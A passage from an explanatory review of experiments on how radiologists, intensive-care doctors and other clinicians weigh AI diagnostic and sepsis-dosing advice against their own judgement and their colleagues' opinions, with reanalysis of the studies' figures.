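| All readings | 100% | +0.002 | −0.077 | −0.054 | +0.001 |

The ideal reader would have cut the average error by roughly a third, but the radiologists gained nothing. A reader whose only mistake was underweighting the AI would have kept about 70% of the possible gain. The second mistake, counting the same evidence twice, removes the rest. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore be a poor remedy on its own, because it would correct the underweighting but give more weight to evidence they were already counting twice.

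Double counting can also make a radiologist too confident when the AI agrees with her, even if she has no preference for advice that matches her own view. If she suspects disease because of a shadow, and the AI is reacting to the same shadow, its agreement is weaker evidence than she thinks. The model can't show whether radiologists also prefer advice that agrees with them, because it gives the AI the same weight whether it supports the radiologist or contradicts her.

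### How firm the estimate of underweighting is

The evidence that radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading is weaker than the gap between 0.26 and 0.88 makes it look. The radiologists tended to overestimate the probability of disease as judged by the panel, reporting 23% on average when only about 15% of the findings were present. The ideal reader corrects for this overestimation, and that correction requires no AI. When the researchers adjusted each radiologist's probabilities to match how often the panel found disease, the average error without the AI or the history fell from 0.226 to 0.187. This drop is about half of the ideal reader's gain in the table.

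The adjustment also changes the weights. With corrected readings as the starting point, the best-fitting model puts 0.60 on the AI and 0.64 on the radiologist's own opinion. These are nearly equal, which by the researchers' definition means very little automation neglect. Both weights are still below 1, so the radiologists made too little of both the AI's evidence and their own. This version fits the data much less closely, so it doesn't simply replace the first. Agarwal and colleagues call their results robust to the correction, which is true of the double counting but overstated for the underweighting. They also did not preregister this part of the analysis.

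*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs, also found automation neglect. Its participants likewise held on to their first assessments, even though the AI was often more accurate.

### Do radiologists know something the AI doesn't?

A radiologist who has read the patient's notes may be right to discount the estimate of an AI that was given only the image. A cloudy patch on an X-ray may be pus, blood or other fluid, and a persistent cough recorded in the notes makes pneumonia more likely.

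Radiologists do contribute something, because among patients to whom the AI gave similar probabilities, they gave higher ones to those who had the finding. Seeing the patient's history also reduced their average error by 4%. That benefit is hard to interpret because the panel that set the correct answers had read the history too, and radiologists who see what the panel saw will agree with it more. When the researchers instead used the average opinion of participants who had *not* seen the history as the correct answer, the history no longer helped.

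Private information still doesn't explain how the radiologists used the AI. If they were discounting its estimate because of what they had read in the notes, they should have moved further towards it when they had only the X-ray. But they moved by almost exactly the same amount with or without the notes. The ideal reader's estimate also takes into account whatever the radiologist knows, to the extent that her own probabilities reflect it.

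The experiment left out some information radiologists have in practice. None of the 324 patients had an earlier X-ray for comparison, and the radiologists could not telephone the referring doctor.

### Leaving the case to one of them

Agarwal and colleagues then asked whether each case, once the AI's estimate is known, should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the estimate. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 and the AI's at nothing. They inferred from the radiologists' follow-up decisions that a false alarm is about half as bad as a missed finding.

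For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI alone should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than about $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take over the cases where the AI is uncertain, but their share never exceeds about 51%, and in most of those cases they do best without seeing the AI's estimate. Ideal readers, by contrast, should see the estimate in most cases once a miss is expensive. Even at $10,000 a miss, the AI could decide 21% of cases alone, because an ideal reader would never overrule it in those cases.

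This is a calculation from the experiment's data, and no hospital has tried it. It treats each finding separately, but a radiologist who still has to check the same X-ray for fractures saves little time by skipping the lungs. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew the easy cases had gone to the software. The split between AI and radiologist also depends on CheXpert's accuracy, and a better model would presumably be assigned more cases.

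### High agreement in four other specialties

Campagner and colleagues reanalysed four experiments in which clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. They report 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, though their descriptions of the four experiments add up to 314 people. Endoscopy accounted for 12,000 of the decisions, so any pooled figure is close to the endoscopy result. Only the spinal X-ray experiment used a real AI, while the others used simulated advice with a fixed accuracy.

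| | Knee MRI | Heart tracings (ECG) | Spinal X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 12 | 21 | 7 | 274 |
| AI's accuracy | 80% | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| Final agreement with the AI | 71% | 79% | 72% | 81% |
| Decisions switched to the AI's answer | 3% | 10% | 19% | 7% |
| Odds of error without AI ÷ odds with AI | 1.06 | 1.61 | 2.00 | 1.21 |
| Self-anchoring score | 6.94 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 1.90 |

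The knee and spine experiments ended with almost the same level of agreement, but the AI halved the odds of error in the spine experiment and made hardly any difference in the knee experiment. The agreement rate is therefore a poor guide to how much an AI reduces errors. Seven orthopaedists reading 12 images each is too small a sample to establish how much such an AI helps in general.

Most of the agreement between clinicians and the AI exists before they see its answer. Two independent judges who are each right about 80% of the time agree on roughly two-thirds of yes-or-no questions. In the knee experiment, radiologists switched to the AI's answer in about 3% of decisions and away from it in another 3%, so they must have initially agreed with it about 71% of the time. The same calculation gives about 58% for the spine experiment. In the ECG experiment, 27% of the final answers that matched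 the AI's were wrong.

The self-anchoring score compares how often clinicians kept a wrong answer despite correct advice with how often they accepted the correction. A score near 7 means the knee radiologists kept roughly six or seven mistakes for every one they let the AI correct. The clinicians in the melanoma data accepted more than half of the AI's corrections.

Campagner and colleagues treat this as a bias and suggest telling such radiologists more about what the technology can do. But the knee radiologists were right 79% of the time unaided and the AI 80%, so a radiologist who always deferred to it would have improved her accuracy by only one percentage point. Unless she could tell good advice from bad, ignoring it made almost no difference to her accuracy. In the ECG experiment, clinicians were right only 56% of the time, so they had more to gain, and they accepted about half of the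 corrections. Some of the variation between specialties may therefore be reasonable.

Radiologists who felt unsure also seemed more open to correction. The self-anchoring score was about 1.5 among the less confident knee radiologists who saw the AI's answer without an explanation, but the group was so small that the true score could be anywhere from 0.3 to 8.6. Campagner and colleagues presented the four experiments mainly as a demonstration of their measures and did not correct for the large number of comparisons.

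One of those measures is meant to cover the cases that most reliance scores leave out, where the clinician and the AI agree from the start. It counts an agreement as appropriate reliance if the clinician becomes more confident when both are right, or less confident when both are wrong. The first criterion is reasonable, but the second would require a doctor to lose confidence because an AI agreed with her, which makes sense only if something else in the case had made her doubt them both.

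## Sepsis in intensive care: the AI against the doctor's own practice

The studies so far all scored decisions against some standard, even if it was only a panel's opinion, but doctors treating sepsis in intensive care often have no such standard. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection injures its own organs, and blood pressure can fall dangerously low. Doctors treat low blood pressure with fluids through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that raise it. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm, so the doctor must decide how much of each to give and when.

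Nobody has established the best doses of fluids and vasopressors for sepsis. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest giving at least 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours (low-certainty evidence) and starting fluids before vasopressors (very low-certainty evidence). After that initial volume, they allow either a generous or a sparing approach to fluids. ARISE FLUIDS, a trial of 1,000 adults with septic shock, compared less fluid and earlier vasopressors with more fluid and later vasopressors. Survival at 90 days was similar, according to the Medical Research Institute of New Zealand's statement *Landmark Australasian Study Finds No Survival Benefit from Earlier Vasopressors*.

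A doctor can't work out the right dose for her patient from an average over 1,000 patients. She can't work it out from the patient's outcome either, because she never sees how the patient would have done on another dose. She therefore has no known answer to check an AI's dose against, and researchers can't sort her decisions into true and false conflicts.

### An AI that learns doses from old records

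The best-known attempt to find better doses is the AI Clinician, a research model from 2018. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues rebuilt it for *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), using the records of 18,143 sepsis patients at an American hospital. The model divides each patient's stay into four-hour periods and uses vital signs, laboratory results and similar data to assign the patient's condition in each period to one of 750 groups. It also records which of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor the doctors gave, with five dose levels for each. Using reinforcement learning, with a reward for survival and a penalty for death, it estimates which treatment in each group leads to the best results over the rest of the stay. It recommends that treatment even if few doctors chose it.

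The records can't show what would have happened to a patient on a different dose. To estimate how well the model's advice would work, researchers give more weight to past patients whose doctors did what the model recommends. But doctors give more vasopressor to sicker patients, who die more often, so a high dose can look harmful when it was only a sign of severe illness.

Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) note in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that critics faulted early models of this type for making nonsensical recommendations and undertreating the sickest patients, and that no such system has entered clinical practice. A doctor may doubt such an AI because they know this history.

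### Twenty-four clinicians thinking aloud

Sivaraman and colleagues showed the rebuilt model's advice to 24 intensive-care clinicians from one American hospital system. Fifteen were attending physicians, the most senior grade, three were fellows in training, and six were advanced practice providers, who aren't physicians but make the same treatment decisions. Each clinician worked through four real patient cases from the records while thinking aloud, the first without AI and the other three with it. For fluids and for vasopressors, they could start or increase the treatment, reduce or stop it, or change nothing. The researchers chose moments when the model's advice differed from what doctors had most often done for similar patients.

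Clinicians chose the AI's full plan in about 42% of decisions made with its advice, compared with 33% of those made without it. Only 24 decisions were made without AI, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Explanations made the advice seem more useful to clinicians but didn't change how often they chose the AI's plan.

For two of the four patients, the AI's plan, reduced to these simple choices, matched the one most attending physicians chose unaided. According to the published counts, clinicians chose the AI's plan in 24 of roughly 36 decisions when it matched this usual plan, and in 6 of roughly 36 when it didn't. Much of that difference doesn't reflect trust, because clinicians who ignore the AI will often pick the usual plan anyway. But in about half of the decisions where the AI and the attending physicians differed, clinicians followed neither.

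The recordings help to explain this. From what clinicians said, Sivaraman and colleagues sorted them into four groups:

| Group | Clinicians | Decisions with AI | AI had no influence | Advice accepted in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Negotiate (accept some parts of the advice) | 12 | 36 | 18 | 6 |
| Consider (accept all of it or none) | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Trust (always accept at least some of it) | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

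The AI had no visible influence on 45 of the 72 decisions. Each clinician's label is based on three decisions, so someone who ignored the AI all three times might have negotiated with it on a fourth patient.

The seven who ignored the AI had mostly settled on a plan already and felt sure of it. In three of their 21 decisions, they didn't mention the recommendation. Advice that matched their plan could reassure them, and conflicting advice more often made them doubt it, but neither changed what they did. Seniority doesn't seem to explain the pattern, since two of the seven weren't attending physicians and both members of the "trust" group were.

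### Their own practice as the standard

Clinicians had no right answer to check the AI against, so they compared it with something they already trusted. Eight expected it to follow the treatment guidelines. Five, most of them experienced, treated their own practice as the standard, and one of these said a recommendation wasn't useful if it was far from what they would do. Some thought of the AI as an average of clinicians less skilled than themselves. This is a misunderstanding, because the model selects treatments for their estimated results, not for how common they are.

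Another clinician wanted to formally test the AI against their own past decisions and, if it matched 95% of them, let it run overnight without waking anyone. An AI that passed this test would repeat most of the clinician's mistakes.

Guidelines can also be too rigid a standard. One clinician rejected a recommendation to start vasopressors because "We never jump straight to vasopressors." The 2026 guidelines suggest giving fluids first, but they allow starting both together in some unstable patients. In ARISE FLUIDS, fewer patients in the early-vasopressor group developed fluid on the lungs (0.6% versus 5.0%). This evidence doesn't support a rule as firm as "never", though it also doesn't show that the AI was right about this patient.

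Clinicians also exposed a real fault in the model by comparing its advice with their own practice. The developers had set the five fluid levels so that each covered a similar number of past doses. Most four-hour periods involved little fluid, so the levels were far below what doctors give in an emergency. One clinician compared the third level, 75 ml over four hours, to "sprinkling water on her". Here, clinicians had good reason to reject advice that differed so much from their usual practice.

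### Accepting part of a recommendation

Half of the clinicians accepted some parts of the advice and changed or rejected others, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiation. Suppose the AI recommends fluids and a vasopressor. A doctor may give the fluids now and add the vasopressor in two hours if blood pressure is still low, accepting the choice of drugs but changing the timing. Clinicians also negotiated over the dose, and in 14 of the group's 36 decisions they agreed with the AI about one treatment but not the other.

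One clinician was willing to let the AI set the exact amount of fluid once its overall plan matched the clinician's own. That is reasonable if matching plans indicate that the AI has assessed the patient correctly. But the clinician had no independent check on the plan, so if both were wrong about it, the clinician could also have accepted a wrong dose.

Clinicians were also more willing to try unfamiliar advice when the patient seemed stable, which is sensible because they would have time to correct a mistake. Sivaraman and colleagues consider negotiation the closest of the four patterns to appropriate reliance, but they had no way to show that negotiated plans were better, and a compromise between a good dose and a bad one may be worse than the good one.

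### Did adapting the advice improve it?

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) used expert ratings to address this in a larger experiment. It gave 228 critical care physicians four to six complicated cases each. Five experts who never saw the AI's output rated every available plan for each case, and a decision counted as optimal if it had the highest rating. The AI was a newer model that finds the 100 most similar past records and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them.

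Physicians chose an optimal plan in 47.1% of decisions without AI and in 56.3% when they saw a single recommendation. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have chosen an optimal plan in only 31.8%. The 9.2-point gain over unaided decisions was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), so the experiment doesn't establish that the advice helped. It does show that physicians can receive mostly poor advice without making noticeably worse decisions.

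The advice still influenced the physicians, though. The treatment plans formed a grid, with fluids on one axis and vasopressors on the other. Physicians who saw a recommendation picked that exact plan in 26.8% of decisions, while unaided physicians picked it in 8.0%. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. When the advice was poor, physicians who saw it also seemed to choose plans one step away from the recommended one more often than unaided physicians did (38.8% against 25.5%, a difference that could be chance). These neighbouring plans were optimal far more often than plans further away.

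The researchers interpret this as physicians reconsidering the case and improving on weak advice. That may be right, but a physician who simply compromises between her own plan and the AI's will also choose a neighbouring plan. Whether the compromise helps depends on which plan is best. Each case also had only one recommendation, so good and poor advice came with different patients, and differences between those patients could explain part of the result.

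Scoring by expert opinion is also limited because the panel would mark the AI down for finding a treatment that works better than experts believe.

### Unsafe doses in a simulated ward

The clinicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' study worked from records and written cases. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors would catch dangerous advice on a simulated ward, with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The London team moved to this setting after an earlier experiment comparing AI doses with colleagues' doses.

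Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors each saw six patients. They prescribed hourly doses of fluid and noradrenaline, a vasopressor, then saw the AI's doses and could change their own. They then said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. The researchers had invented all the advice. It was safe for four patients and involved extreme under- or overdosing for the other two, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves and raised blood pressure. The researchers told the doctors that the AI had done well on past records but had not yet been tried on new patients.

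Doctors changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials (46%), so they didn't disregard the AI. They would have stopped the dose in 83% of the unsafe trials and 29% of the safe ones. Since there were twice as many safe trials as unsafe ones, about four in ten of the doses they would have stopped were safe.

Festor and colleagues give a figure of 92% for unsafe advice, which also counts doctors who asked for a senior or second opinion. That figure is generous because many of these requests weren't a response to the danger. Doctors had wanted such an opinion in 40% of trials before they saw any advice. The 92% also isn't comparable with the 29% for safe advice, which doesn't count such requests.

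Even 83% against 29% is much better discrimination than the melanoma clinicians managed, but the unsafe doses were meant to look wrong to most clinicians. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. "Unsafe" therefore largely meant "far from what doctors would give". The experiment shows that doctors notice such doses, but it can't show whether they would notice a harmful dose close to their own or accept a beneficial one far from it.

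Doctors could also be influenced by a dose they recognised as dangerous. Vasopressor prescriptions shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice, but Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in the weight of advice. A doctor who moves a fifth of the way towards the AI's dose will move much further if that dose is extreme. For fluids, the average shift was smaller after unsafe advice (40 against 80 ml an hour). In one scenario, unsafe advice markedly influenced vasopressor doses, but the effect was no longer apparent among doctors who hadn't asked for a second opinion. A senior colleague might therefore have caught some of the worst changes.

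### Where the doctors looked

Nineteen of the doctors provided usable eye-tracking data. Nagendran and colleagues counted an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Doctors didn't look appreciably more at the explanations beside it, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference. They also didn't look back more often at the monitor, the chart or the mannequin to work out what was wrong.

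The doctors had just examined the patient, so they may not have needed to look again. But they would also behave this way if they were comparing the AI's dose with one they already had in mind. The explanations could hardly have exposed the unsafe advice, because the researchers showed the same explanations with the safe and unsafe versions of each case.

### When the doctor's own dose is unusual

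If doctors judge advice by its distance from their own dose, the check is only as reliable as that dose. The 19 doctors' first fluid prescriptions differed from the group's mean by an average of 217 ml an hour, so the same recommendation could seem ordinary to one doctor and reckless to another.

Festor and colleagues tested whether doctors with unusual first doses let more unsafe advice through. Those who missed more unsafe doses tended to start further from the group's mean, but the correlation wasn't statistically significant. Doctors failed to stop unsafe advice only about 13 times in the whole experiment, so a real link could easily have gone undetected.

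The test also treats doctors whose first dose is far above the mean the same as those whose first dose is far below it. If the AI recommends a massive overdose, a doctor who starts unusually high is closer to it than her colleagues are and may let it pass, while one who starts unusually low is further away and more likely to stop it. A better test would compare each decision to stop the AI with the gap between the AI's dose and that doctor's own first dose.

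### What the check lets through and what it blocks

A doctor who accepts the AI's dose only when it is close to her own has a safety check that doesn't require knowing the correct dose. The check will stop a gross overdose, but it will also reject a dose that is much better than hers and accept a harmful one similar to what she was about to give.

Developers build these systems to improve on current practice, so the AI must sometimes recommend what most doctors would not. Festor and colleagues call the result a "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which the advice may be better on average but the doctor can't tell its improvements from its errors. If she accepts advice that differs more from her own practice, she accepts more improvements and more errors.

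How sceptical a doctor should be of advice far from her own choice depends on how often such advice is good. In the experiment with 228 physicians, the AI's recommendations were usually worse than the physicians' own choices, so scepticism was justified. Sivaraman and colleagues (2026) had estimated from 6,928 past patients that the same AI would do better than the doctors who treated them. That estimated advantage disappeared in patients with many abnormal test results or widely differing treatment options, where a doctor is most likely to want help.

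Some of the 24 clinicians asked for a randomised trial, which would give doctors a reason to trust unusual advice. They also said that good trial results wouldn't replace their judgement of an individual patient. But if doctors in the trial overrode the AI whenever it departed from their usual practice, patients would get largely the same treatment with or without it, and the trial would do little to test the unusual advice.

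A bedside test could sometimes show whether the AI's recommendation was right. Eleven of the 24 clinicians said they would want to gather more information at the bedside. One described raising the patient's legs, which sends blood back to the heart, and using ultrasound to judge how much fluid to give. The 2026 guidelines also suggest, on low-certainty evidence, measuring the response to a leg raise or a small amount of fluid. Such a test can count for or against an unusual recommendation. But the clinician who described the leg raise proposed it for cases where "the AI was disagreeing with me", so if the two agreed on a wrong dose, it would go untested.

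## What other doctors think: the effect of peer consensus

A doctor who can't check an AI's recommended dose against a correct answer can still ask what other doctors would do, and may trust their judgment more than the AI's. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support for medical emergencies, a senior surgeon said, "I know how my colleagues are trained and it gives me confidence", but did not have the same confidence in the AI.

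A doctor can form an impression of her colleagues' opinions in different ways. She may see what they decided about this patient or similar patients, or believe, without having asked, that they would agree. She may also know that they use the software, from which she learns about the tool's reputation but nothing about this patient.

### Colleagues' doses against the AI's

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) compared advice from other doctors with advice from an AI. Eighty-six intensive-care doctors each worked through 16 written sepsis cases, the first four for practice, and set an hourly dose of fluid and vasopressor for each patient. Some cases came without advice. The rest came with the doses that other doctors had given similar patients, with a dose from the AI Clinician, or with the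 AI's dose and a short explanation. Every doctor worked under all four conditions but with different patients in each, so the study compared the doses that different doctors set for the same patient.

| Shown with the patient's data | Shift in fluid dose (ml/h) | p | Shift in vasopressor dose (micrograms/kg/min) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' doses | 70 | 0.872 | 0.04 | 0.201 |
| AI's dose | 90 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
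| AI's dose and explanation | 85 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The shift is the distance from the doses of doctors who saw the same patient without advice, whether up or down.

The data don't support the sharp contrast that first appears, in which the doctors followed the AI and took little notice of other doctors. A shift of 70 ml/h seems inconsistent with a p-value of 0.872. The most likely reason is that the test compared average doses, where increases for some patients cancel out decreases for others, while the shift counts both. Other doctors' doses could therefore have had a large influence without changing the average. But any two groups of doctors will differ somewhat by chance, so part of each shift would have appeared without any advice.

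The researchers also don't report testing whether the AI's shift differs from the colleagues' shift. For fluids, the difference is 20 ml/h. If the published standard deviations (86 and 83) describe the spread across the 24 patients, the standard error of that difference is about 24 ml/h, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The AI and the peers also recommended different doses. The researchers chose nine of the patients because the AI's dose of fluid, vasopressor or both differed from what doctors had given. Suppose a doctor would give a patient 100 ml/h unaided, her peers typically gave 120, and the AI recommends 200. If she moves 30% of the way towards each recommendation, she shifts by 6 ml/h for her peers and 30 ml/h for the AI, though she trusts them equally. Nagendran and colleagues accept that the peer and AI suggestions therefore aren't directly comparable, but they still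 describe the AI as more influential. The weight of advice would have allowed for the difference, but nobody can calculate it without each doctor's initial judgement.

The format may also have mattered. The AI gave a single number, while the colleagues' doses appeared as a plot of the whole range. A doctor can usually find her own dose somewhere in such a plot and feel no need to change it.

These colleagues were also strangers who had treated patients in Boston between 2001 and 2012. A dose chosen by a respected consultant on the same ward might influence doctors much more. The experiment therefore can't establish whether doctors defer more to colleagues than to an AI, though it found no evidence that they do.

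Seeing what others had done made doctors' doses less varied when the advice was lower than the average unaided dose, but more varied when it was higher. This happened with all three kinds of advice. Afterwards, the doctors rated how useful it would be to see colleagues' and AI doses together. The average rating was 2.98 out of 5 among doctors still in training and 2.39 among senior doctors.

### What doctors make of the count

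To find out how doctors use information about their peers' choices, Sivaraman and colleagues had 25 intensive-care fellows think aloud about complicated sepsis cases. Some screens showed how many of the 100 most similar past patients had received each treatment plan. One version of these screens also highlighted any plan that more than 60 of those patients had received.

One fellow was inclined to withhold fluids and felt reassured that this was "what's commonly done". Another wanted to stop fluids and give diuretics, drugs that remove fluid from the body, then saw that "pretty much nobody did that" and looked for another approach. Fellows dropped a plan for this reason in four cases. Others rejected the majority's choice. One suspected that the earlier doctors had felt they had to do something when waiting would have been better. Two of the 24 clinicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' earlier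 study likewise thought that many doctors give too much fluid.

Doctors can also infer too much from a count of their peers' choices. One patient was a woman in her eighties who might need a ventilator if she received more fluid. Many fellows were choosing between fluids and vasopressors, and all those who saw that most doctors had withheld vasopressors gave fluids. The count was evidence against vasopressors, but it didn't show that fluids were right. The doctor who had treated her gave diuretics. Only five or six fellows saw any one screen for a given patient, so this is an illustration, not a measured effect.

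Some fellows were also reassured when the screen showed no consensus, because it suggested that several plans were acceptable. Doctors who look to their colleagues because a case is hard will often find them divided. In the experiment with 228 physicians, Sivaraman and colleagues found that doctors without advice chose, between them, an average of 7.7 different plans for the same patient, out of 14 to 16 available.

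All these counts describe what doctors did for similar patients. A closer test of peer consensus would be to show clinicians what share of their colleagues endorsed the AI's advice for the current patient, but no such experiment seems to exist.

### A second opinion beside the AI's

The closest available evidence comes from outside medicine. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) had 428 online workers decide whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw the answers of an AI that was correct on 15 of the 20. Three of the four groups saw a second opinion from another worker, who had judged the reviews alone. These peers agreed with the AI on 77%, 51% or 30% of the reviews, depending on the group.

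Second opinions from peers made people rely less on the AI, and reliance dropped further the more often the peers disagreed with it. People rejected more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy didn't change significantly.

We can calculate the effect of a single agreement or disagreement from the researchers' regression. The table gives the chance that a typical participant's answer matched the AI's in the group whose peers agreed with the AI most often.

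| Second opinion | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 79% |
| Peer agreed with the AI | 83% | 71% |
| Peer disagreed with the AI | 67% | 55% |

When a peer disagreed with the AI, reliance fell by at least 20 percentage points, whether the AI was right or wrong. When a peer agreed with the AI, reliance on correct advice fell from 87% to 83%, which could be chance, and reliance on wrong advice fell from 79% to 71%, which is statistically significant. Lu and colleagues suspect that people used disagreement as a rough sign of the AI's quality and made little effort to work out who was right.

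Some of the peers deserved much less attention than they got. Those in the lowest group agreed with the AI on about 6 of the 20 reviews. The AI was wrong on only 5, so the peer must have been wrong in at least 9 of the 14 disagreements. Their dissent still reduced reliance on the AI about as much as dissent from the better peers did.

Whether a second opinion helps therefore depends on how accurate the AI is. With the peers who agreed most often, people accepted wrong AI advice about 12 percentage points less often and rejected correct AI advice about 6 points more often. If those figures held for every AI, second opinions would improve accuracy only when the AI was right less than about two-thirds of the time. With a more accurate AI, second opinions would make clinicians less accurate, unless the clinicians were better than these workers at telling which adviser was right.

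A third experiment, with 336 workers, gave a more hopeful result. The second opinion appeared only on request, and just over a third of those who had the option ever used it. Lu and colleagues compared the 31 who had consulted high-agreement peers with people of similar age, education and other traits who had no such option. The 31 accepted wrong advice less often (47% against 61%) without rejecting significantly more correct advice. But people who choose to ask may be more careful to begin with, and matching can't fully remove that difference.

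Unanimity did raise reliance in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which gave lay people advice from panels of AIs. Participants switched to the AIs' answer more often when all three AIs on a panel agreed than when the panel was split. This may not conflict with the result from Lu and colleagues, who didn't record what their participants thought before seeing the advice. Many of those whose peer agreed with the AI had probably reached the same answer themselves, in which case the advice couldn't have changed their minds.

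### Does it matter who gives the advice?

In their second experiment, with 516 workers, Lu and colleagues told some that the second opinion came from another worker and others that it came from another AI, though the opinions came from the same pool. The stated source made no significant difference to how much people relied on the main AI.

Doctors don't consistently favour human advisers. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians received correct advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human radiologist, and they rated the advice labelled as AI higher in quality. In contrast, *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a survey experiment on the public, found that people rated advice from a nurse as more credible than advice from an AI. But the label mattered less than whether the advice was intuitive. If clinicians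 behave the same way, doctors may resist advice that contradicts them about as much when it comes from a colleague as when it comes from software.

A doctor can argue with a real colleague, but not with a label. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* suggests that doctors may look for confirmation in the output of automated systems instead of evaluating it critically, because these systems are harder to engage in dialogue. A radiologist on the telephone can ask what the doctor is worried about, explain what she saw and change her mind. The experiments above presented a colleague's opinion only as a dose or a one-word answer, so they may well underestimate the effect of a real second opinion.

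### What colleagues would think of the doctor

A doctor's belief about what her colleagues would say can affect her even if she never consults them, partly because other doctors may later judge her decision. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, a randomised experiment, German physicians assessed a fictional physician's treatment decision. They rated the decision more favourably when it followed standard care. When the AI had recommended non-standard care, whether the physician accepted or rejected the advice made no meaningful difference to their ratings.

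A doctor who expects such judgements has good reason to welcome advice that matches usual practice, since following it will look right to everyone. Unusual advice protects her less because she will have to explain her decision whether she follows it or not, even though colleagues won't blame her much more for following it than for ignoring it.

Other doctors may think less of a clinician for consulting AI at all. *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) showed each of 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins one of three versions of a case in which a physician recommends a new diabetes drug. The recommendation was the same in all three. On a scale from 1 to 7, clinicians rated the physician's skill at 5.93 when the case didn't mention AI, 4.99 when the physician used generative AI to verify the decision, and 3.79 when it was the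 main decision-making tool. Ratings of general competence were almost identical to these.

The same clinicians thought generative AI somewhat useful for accurate assessment (4.30 out of 7, and 4.96 for a version customised by their institution). A clinician can find a tool useful and still suspect that a physician who relies on it for a routine diabetes prescription is unsure of the subject. The sample came from one health system, where about 4,000 clinicians received the invitation, and those with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to reply. The survey took place in August and September 2024, and Yang and colleagues expect attitudes to change as more doctors use AI.

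They measured what clinicians think of a colleague, but not whether doctors expect this judgement or change their decisions because of it. If doctors do expect it, the effect would resemble confirmation bias. A doctor who keeps her own diagnosis after the AI agrees need not mention the AI to anyone. One who drops her diagnosis for the AI's has to tell colleagues that the software changed her mind, so she may prefer to override it even if she thinks it is probably right.

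### Knowing that colleagues use the tool

For *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 of the 31 doctors who had used a new AI at a public clinic in Singapore. The AI sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal, and doctors can act on a normal result before a radiologist has reported on the image. A radiologist still checks every X-ray by the following day.

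One doctor spoke of a "herd effect" and expected to be put off the tool if many colleagues weren't using it. Another said that the team's approval would make the tool more credible. Stories also spread, such as one in which the AI detected a collapsed lung and the patient got prompt care. Such a story shows that the AI can catch a serious problem, but gives little indication of how often it raises false alarms, which several doctors complained about. During ten weeks of the pilot, the AI marked 70% of the X-rays as abnormal.

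Popularity also offered legal reassurance. One doctor thought that a widely used tool of recognised quality could help to defend a decision, while one still being trialled could not. This is a sensible reason to prefer a popular tool, but being easier to defend in court doesn't make a tool more accurate. Another doctor objected that wide use "doesn't necessarily mean that it's correct", and that the doctor who acted on the result is the one who has to call the patient back.

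The interviews show that doctors think their colleagues influence them. Kuang and colleagues didn't compare anyone's use of the tool with that of their peers, so the interviews don't show how strong that influence is. The clinic had also introduced the tool for everyone, so doctors may have used it because management wanted them to.

Whether a tool's popularity is evidence of its accuracy depends on why colleagues like it. If ten colleagues had each compared its results with radiologists' later reports and been satisfied, their approval would reflect a good deal of testing. If most adopted it because others had, their number adds very little evidence. If they trust it because it usually agrees with them, as some of the Singapore doctors did, a doctor who relies on their approval is indirectly judging the AI by how often it agrees with those colleagues.

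### When consensus is evidence and when it repeats one error

The same doubt applies to colleagues' opinions about a particular patient. The formula for working out an AI's accuracy from how often it agrees with a doctor also works for a colleague, but again only if the doctor and the colleague make their mistakes independently.

Suppose a dermatologist shows a photograph of a mole to colleagues who each judge 80 moles in 100 correctly. If they judge it separately and their errors are independent, any three who agree are almost certainly right. Now suppose that 12 moles in every 100 mislead everyone, perhaps because they are melanomas that look like typical harmless moles. Each colleague judges 80 of the other 88 correctly, with independent errors, and so is still right 80% of the time overall. But their agreement is now much weaker evidence that they are right.

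| Colleagues who all agree | Chance they are right if errors are independent | Chance they are right if 12 moles in 100 mislead everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 98% | 85% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 74% |

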